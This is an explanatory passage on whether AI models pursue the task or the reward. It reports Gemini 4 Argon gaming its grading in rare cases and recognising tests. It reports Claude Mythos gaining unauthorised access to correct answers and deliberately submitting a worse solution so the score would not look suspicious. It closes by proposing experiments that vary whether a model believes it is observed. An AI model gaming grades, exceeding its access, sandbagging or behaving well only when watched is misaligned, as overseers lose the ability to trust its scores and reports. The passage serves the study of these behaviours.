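Google's evidence about Gemini 4 Argon, a model it announced in October 2026, is more reassuring but less informative. Dragan and Popa report that Argon tried to game its grading in rare cases during training, and that it didn't sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to tempt it to. The rare attempts could come from a goal about the reward signal or from an occasional habit. The many honest attempts don't show whether Argon pursues the task or the reward either, because honest work is often the best way to score well.

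*Gemini 4 Argon*, thezvi's commentary on Google's safety report, says that Argon also recognises tests much more often than its predecessors, though it is unclear how much this affects the results. The commentary quotes Argon deciding against a hack because it would "become a famous example of a deceptive AI in a research paper". The quoted reason concerns how the hack would look to people, not the task or the grade.

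A model may give up part of its score to avoid suspicion. Højmark and colleagues cite a case in which Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model, gained unauthorised access to the correct answers and deliberately submitted a worse solution, reasoning that a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". An honest attempt at the task would not have used the answers, and a model that wanted only the highest score would have submitted the perfect solution unless it expected to lose the reward if someone noticed.

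Researchers could investigate such cases by using synthetic documents to change whether a model believes anyone will read its transcripts, without changing its beliefs about the automatic score. A model that pursued only the score would cheat in both conditions, and one that pursued the task would cheat in neither. If a model cheated only when it expected no readers, its good behaviour would depend on believing it was observed.
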